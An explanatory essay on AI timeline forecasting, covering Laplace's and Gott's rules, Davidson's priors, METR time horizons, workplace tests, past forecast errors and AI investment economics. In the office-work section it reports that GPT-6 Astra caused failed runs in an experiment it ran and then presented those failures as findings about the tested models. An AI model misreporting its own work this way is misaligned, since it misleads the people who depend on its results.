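The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow if we knew only that it had risen every day so far. His answer applies to any series of trials that share the same unknown chance of success, provided that every chance between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the result with billiard balls. One ball rolls across a table, and its stopping point is marked. Each later ball is a trial that succeeds if the ball stops to the left of the mark, so a mark further to the right means a higher chance of success. If n balls have all failed, they and the mark divide the table into n + 2 gaps. Because every left-to-right order of the balls was equally likely, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. Only the gap at the far left counts as a success, so the chance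 of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

The chance of m more failures in a row is the product of the chances of each failure. Nearly everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If each year from 1957 to 2026 counts as one failed trial for human-level AI, then n = 70 and the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of success within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

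### Gott's argument

By Laplace's rule, then, the wait has about a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he saw a 50% chance that the wall was in the middle half of its life. During that half, the time remaining falls from three times the wall's age to a third of it. He therefore gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

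Under Gott's rule, the chance that something will last for at least another Y times its present age is 1 ÷ (1 + Y). The wait for human-level AI has lasted seventy years, and ten years is a seventh of that, so the chance that the wait lasts at least ten more years is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/7), or 87.5%. The chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years is therefore 12.5%, almost the same as Laplace's figure.

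*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains the small difference. Laplace's answer depends on how long each trial lasts. After a decade without an earthquake, the chance of another quiet decade is 67% if the decade counts as one trial, but 52% if it counts as ten. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches Gott's 50%. After seventy years without human-level AI, the length of a trial hardly matters. The chance that it arrives in the next decade is 11% with ten-year trials and 12.5% with one-month trials.

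Fusion forecasts have followed a similar pattern. Turchi (2022) writes in *Fusion power's future* that, over sixty years around the field, he heard the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, and thirty years away when they were thirty. He calls fusion "a self-similar problem, where the only time scale is the elapsed time". He was describing promises rather than probabilities, but Gott's rule would have given a 50% chance of a reactor by the same dates.

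If the count for fusion starts in 1951, Gott's rule also gives a commercial plant about a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Fusion and human-level AI get nearly the same number because people have worked on them for about the same time. Turchi points out that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. He thinks engineers succeeded partly because they could build and test new versions quickly, which is much harder with fusion machines.

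In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that Gott's reasoning holds only for something whose age you don't know. Once you know the age, you also need to consider how long such things usually last. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old among his colleagues' pets and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered him odds of 2 to 1. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

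Caves accepts the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, but often somebody can. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs, who next won baseball's World Series in 2016, had gone a century without a title. Under Gott's rule, they had a 50% chance of going another 99 years without one, compared with 3.5% if all 30 teams had an equal chance each year.

### Starting dates, unequal years and visible progress

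The starting date is also a choice. The dates below come from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Applying Laplace's rule to each date gives the percentages.

| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | Failed years by 2026 | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent rational thought in symbols | 376 | 2.6% |
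| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth conference | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 27% |

Counting years equally is also hard to defend. In Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades. If research effort grows by 11% a year, the cumulative total doubles about every six and a half years, so the latest six and a half years contain as much work as all the years before them.

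A comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a similar point about Gott's argument. If the number of people wondering when AI will arrive grows exponentially, a typical person in that group lives about one doubling time before it arrives, not halfway through the wait. That would shorten the expected wait from seventy years to perhaps ten or less, but only if the growth continues until AI arrives.

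A more basic problem is that Laplace's rule uses only whether human-level AI arrived in a given year, so a year of rapid progress counts as one failure, the same as a year of no progress.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to fix the first two problems and deliberately left the third for later. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only that nobody had built AGI and how much effort went into AI each year.

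He thought the worst feature of Laplace's rule was its starting point. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Nobody should have been that hopeful in 1956, even after reading Simon. Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, written 1/N. In his usual version, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

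1 ÷ (N + n).

Laplace's rule sets N = 2, and seventy failures cut its yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72. If N is 300, the same failures cut it only from 1/300 to 1/370, so someone who expected AGI to be very hard from the start has learned little from the long wait. Davidson concludes that the failures alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%, and that a forecast that low has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would take centuries.

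He based the first-trial probability on four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability for one year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
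| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All of them were successes, so he lowered his estimate to allow for selection effects. The estimate from the second class assumes only two past transformations. The third class is a check on the method, because giving every ambitious project a high probability would imply several world-changing technologies each decade. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak.

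This kind of prior doesn't need a real first trial, despite the unfortunate name "first-trial probability". A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years, and people can argue about that 25% directly. This answers a commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the report, who called such priors "useless" because AI research has no clear-cut first trial.

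Davidson then counted trials in three ways. When each calendar year was a trial and the first trial had a 1/300 chance of success, the probability of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, was 4%.

His second method counted a trial each time the total research done to date grew by 1%. He used percentages because he had little idea how much research AGI would need, even to within a factor of ten. He assumed that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. This meant more trials before 2036, which raised the estimate to 8%.

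The third method counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system as one trial. To set a first-trial probability, Davidson had to compare the value of computing with that of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing. He also tried biological yardsticks, such as the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years. His central estimate from computing was 15%.

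| How trials are counted | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the methods by giving each a weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely before 2021. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Laplace's rule gave 20% by 2036 from the same starting point.

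The width of that range is probably more informative than the 8%. Davidson chose the weights by intuition, and reasonable people could choose a first-trial probability three times higher or lower. His check on the model's structure is more reassuring. When he assumed researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chance started much lower but was within a factor of two of the simpler model's after about fifty years.

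### What has happened to the inputs since 2021

In Davidson's central case, spending on computing for the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion by 2036, while computing became 100 times cheaper. Together, those changes imply that the computing power used in the largest run would double about every 13 months.

Growth seems to have been faster than that. Epoch AI data in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* show the world's AI computing capacity doubling every seven months. The comparison is rough because these data measure total capacity rather than the size of the largest run. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an analysis of 2020 to 2025 data that found Davidson and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had underestimated growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That criticism probably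 concerns a later model of Davidson's, but the 2021 report made similarly cautious assumptions.

Faster growth means that more trials have already failed, but also that more will take place before 2036. The second effect is larger in Davidson's formula, so faster growth raises the estimate if that growth continues.

Each year without success lowers the probability. Davidson calculated in advance that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The 4.6% figure uses his original assumptions about growth, so it is probably somewhat too low by his own method.

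### Updating the starting figure

Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point, to adjust for evidence he had left out, such as what current AI systems can do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. If A is the arrival of human-level AI within ten years and E is a new piece of evidence, then

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)].

P(A) is the starting figure, and P(E | A) is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI is going to arrive within ten years. Suppose that chance is 80%, but the chance of seeing the same evidence if AI is further away is only 4%. Starting from Laplace's 12.3%, the new probability is

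0.80 × 0.123 ÷ (0.80 × 0.123 + 0.04 × 0.877) = 74%.

If the two chances were 60% and 40% instead, the probability would rise only to 17%. All the likelihoods in the next table are invented to show how the rule works. Its last two columns start from Laplace's figure and Davidson's 4.6%.

| Chance of the evidence if AI arrives within ten years | Chance if it does not | Ratio | Starting from 12.3% | Starting from 4.6% |
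|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 3% | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 80% | 4% | 20 | 74% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 93% | 83% |

When the evidence is weak, the forecast depends more on the choice between Laplace's and Davidson's starting points than on the evidence. But if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, both starting points lead to a forecast that AI will probably arrive within the decade.

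The hard part is estimating how often the same evidence would appear if AI were still far away. The 1954 translation demonstration, for example, had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because its developers could have staged it whether useful systems were near or far away.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence more than once. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 12.3% to 32%. If the three are reports of the same advance, the probability should rise only to 17%.

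## Whether transformative AI belongs with the late technologies

Many companies already pay for AI, whereas nobody has ever bought electricity from a fusion plant. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). This is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat fusion's history, but a weaker reason to expect transformative AI soon, since Mobileye was selling collision warnings years before anyone could ride in a driverless taxi.

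### Tasks with checkable answers

Many forecasters rely on a measure of progress from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff give models tasks, mainly in software, and time skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it. If the best horizon is H today and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

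H × 2^(t/d).

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, a rate that would have brought them to about nine hours by November 2026. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An early 2026 forecast, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had put growth at the same rate but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

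METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

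Fusion researchers also had a steep curve, but it measured the plasma and left out materials and cost. METR's curve has a similar gap because it mostly covers tasks whose results a computer can check. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are, and so can't measure how fast AI is improving.

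In mathematics, high test scores did lead to real results. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The same month, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its employees' jobs by giving them 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models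 it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Neither model met the full standard on any task.

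There is a similar gap in freelance work, but it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional produced. The best model matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began and on 15.8% about eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

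Companies have seen much less change in their profits. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share had not changed in a year, even though more organisations were using AI widely.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasters have relied on the wrong data. He compares extrapolations of METR's curve, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some critics replied that employees may give AI tasks that nobody could complete, and others that Anthropic,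 which has published less, may be well ahead. Both objections are reasonable, but they would have to explain a very large gap.

The benchmark and workplace results are compatible because training a model by trial and error works well on problems with checkable answers but less well when success is slow to appear or hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. However, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

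Weak results at work may also hide progress. A model that does 80% of a job well may save little time if someone has to check and repair every output. Once it does the whole job reliably, the employer can hand the job over to it. Epoch has already handed over a simple chart-making task, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow or too fast

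Since 2020, forecasts of how well AI would do at mathematics have often been much too cautious. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and one question was when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

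| Forecast | Made | For | Happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% on MATH (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 2021 | 2025 | 2022 | −3 years |
| Olympiad gold (AI experts) | 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | −5 years |
| Olympiad gold (superforecasters) | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | −10 years |
| A famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | −24 years |
| AI agents change companies' output (Altman) | 2025 | 2025 | Not yet, judging by profits | At least +1 year |

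Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. McKinsey's survey respondents also expected changes to work too soon. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, about twice the share who later reported a reduction.

Some forecasts are hard to score even after their date has passed. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers. His forecast was roughly on time if he meant those companies, but too early if he meant all the world's programmers.

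These forecasts are well known because they were wrong, so they don't show how often AI forecasters err. They do suggest that people have expected AI to solve problems with checkable answers later than it did, and to take over jobs sooner than it did. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI solved the problem first, by a wide margin. Everything else may come sooner than expected too, or mathematics, like chess, may have been a poor guide to the difficulty of other work.

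Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best AI time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on Planned Obsolescence, she called this guess much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first guess, although METR had changed the tasks.

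### How the expected dates have moved

Most forecasters have brought their dates forward since 2020, some of them by decades.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could do every occupation | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
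| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | General AI | About 50 years away (in 2020) | About 5 years away (in 2024) |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |
| Kokotajlo | AI that replaces programmers at AI companies | Late 2029 (around January 2026) | Mid-2028 (in April 2026) |

The answers to the two survey questions are 69 years apart, even though both ask what machines could do rather than what employers would adopt, and an occupation is only a set of tasks. Any single date from such a survey therefore depends partly on how the question was worded. The survey also predates most of the progress described above, so its dates are probably too late. In 2025, a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave about a 23% chance to the fastest of several scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

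Heads of AI companies give earlier dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These companies need to raise money, so their dates deserve some suspicion, but Metaculus users had no such motive and moved their forecasts almost as far.

The leaders' forecast may be impossible to score because AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most actual jobs. A company could therefore announce success on time while most work continued much as before.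 Critics can also keep denying that AGI has arrived by dropping each ability from their definition once a machine has it.

### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Forecasts of very early arrival mostly depend on AI taking over AI research. *AI 2027* presents a month-by-month scenario in which this happens during 2027 and soon leads to machines far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues said afterward that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

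Lifland and Kokotajlo have been unusually willing to check their own work. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to 75% in July. Between those two estimates, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their forecast dates more than a year earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly in August.

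Their largest recent change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Measured in doublings, AI's share is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

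All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Their simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

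If progress stayed at 1.7 times its old speed, ten years of work would take just under six. The more extreme forecasts need the speed-up to keep growing, as better AI produces better AI faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check whether "twice as fast" is right, and Lewis would doubt that it has a clear meaning.

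METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either a newer or an older model. Those with the newer model matched the older-model group's final result after about 4.4 hours. Choosing which experiments to run is a different skill, and models have done worse on tasks that need that kind of judgement.

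The strongest reason to treat AI differently from the earlier cases is that it may speed up its own development. Half-working AI systems already write code for their developers, whereas an experimental fusion machine could not do any of the design work for the next one. However, this claim also has the least public evidence.

### Late invention and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and persuading people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the whole process to take decades even if methods improve quickly, and compare it to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and work to suit the motors, which took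 about forty years.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. They also argued that a company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can get so far ahead of deployment, because developers learn much of what they need from deploying their systems.

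In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement. Both expected AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and they agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about the invention of such a system. Kapoor said in November 2026 that the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and that researchers needed to do much more work of this kind.

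The evidence on adoption so far is mixed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology. But the history of radiology shows that hospitals can buy a tool without changing who does the job, and laws and insurance rules change more slowly than software. Physical work needs robots, which someone has to build one at a time, and data centres need power stations and grid connections. Forecasts about physical machines have usually done worse than forecasts about software, so robots and power supply are the most likely causes of a long delay. People who expect an explosion of AI research reply that enough artificial engineers would solve these problems too, but those engineers would still need time to build and test their solutions.

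AI could transform the economy by about 2045 in two different ways. It might be able to do nearly all office work by 2028 and then take 17 years to spread, a little faster than the worldwide average for personal computers and mobile phones. Or it might not be able to do this work until 2040 and then spread in five years. An office worker might experience the two in much the same way, but someone trying to make AI safe would have about two years before such systems exist in the first case and fourteen in the second. Slow adoption by ordinary companies might do little to delay Ord's deadline, the point where AI could take over from humanity.

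### AI spending as a bet on timing

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and planned to spend far more in 2026. They can recover this money without transformative AI, but only if revenue from customers rises a lot and soon, because chips lose value quickly.

Suppose a company spends $100 on chips that will be useful for five years, and its investors want a 10% return. The chips must earn $26.40 a year. If customers arrive two years late, the chips earn nothing in the first two years and have only three left. The income is then worth $54 at the time of purchase, a loss of 46%. A power plant with a 40-year life would lose only 18% from the same delay.

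| | Chips (5 years) | Power plant (40 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Income needed each year per $100 | $26.40 | $10.20 |
| Value if income starts on time | $100 | $100 |
| Value if income starts two years late | $54 | $82 |

Owners of AI chips, like owners of Lisp machines in the 1980s, cannot simply wait for better AI, although data centre buildings and power connections will last longer. The chips can run today's AI services in the meantime, so most will earn something. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI, but most planned to spend more on it.

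Who would lose from a delay depends on how each company raised its money. The four large companies have other profitable businesses, as General Motors did when it funded Cruise. Firms that borrow to build data centres, or that have promised to buy computing power years ahead, are more like WPPSS. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion. That plan required revenue to grow enormously within a few years.

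Financial disappointment could also delay transformative AI. New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and recent progress has depended heavily on it. If investors stopped paying for that growth, forecasts based on the recent trend would fail because funding fell short of what they assumed, as happened with ERDA's 1976 fusion plan. Unlike the fusion laboratories, which depended entirely on Congress for funding, AI companies have customers.

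### AI beside the earlier cases

| Technology | Useful product at the time of the forecasts | Cost of another copy | Main problem left to solve | What slowed wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | None | Billions of dollars | Net electricity from a durable plant | Nothing to use yet |
| Cheap nuclear electricity | None in 1954, power stations soon after | Very high | Construction cost | Price |
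| Machine translation | None | Almost nothing | Ambiguity and knowledge of the world | Poor quality |
| Human-level AI (1957–1973) | A few narrow programs | Low, but computers were expensive | Perception, common sense and learning | Nothing to use |
| Driverless cars | Driver assistance | One car | Rare situations | Proof of safety, city-by-city preparation |
| Automated radiology | Narrow tools | Almost nothing | The full range of scans and duties | Law, insurance and growing demand |
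| Transformative AI (2026) | General assistants and coding agents | Low and falling | Judgement, reliability and physical work | Organisations, regulation and infrastructure |

Fusion is the weakest comparison because AI developers can test a new version within weeks, sell it, and spend the income on the next one. Nuclear power is comparable only in showing that a technology can arrive on time without bringing the promised benefit. McKinsey's flat profit figures are an early sign that this could happen with AI, though a few years of weak profits would not be unusual for a new technology.

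Current forecasts of transformative AI resemble the AI forecasts of the 1960s mostly in what they claim. Simon and Minsky were extrapolating from programs that each did one narrow thing, and their critics could name abilities that no machine had, such as recognising objects and understanding ordinary sentences. Current models can do both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and test software, and it scored 72.6% on a test of such computer tasks.

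Machine translation is a closer match to transformative AI, and its history is more encouraging for people who expect early arrival. Much of the technology that finally gave computers enough knowledge of the world to translate is the same technology that forecasters are now extrapolating. Once the software was good enough, it reached hundreds of millions of people within about a decade.

The driverless car is probably the best guide to how transformative AI could be late. Like AI developers today, its developers had impressive demonstrations, plenty of money and products on sale, but they missed their dates because the last few per cent of situations took years to handle. The delay was a few years for a first service and longer for wide use, but much shorter than for fusion or translation. Any delay to AI could be shorter in office work, where mistakes are rarely fatal and a person can check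 the result, and longer across the whole economy, since driving is only one job.
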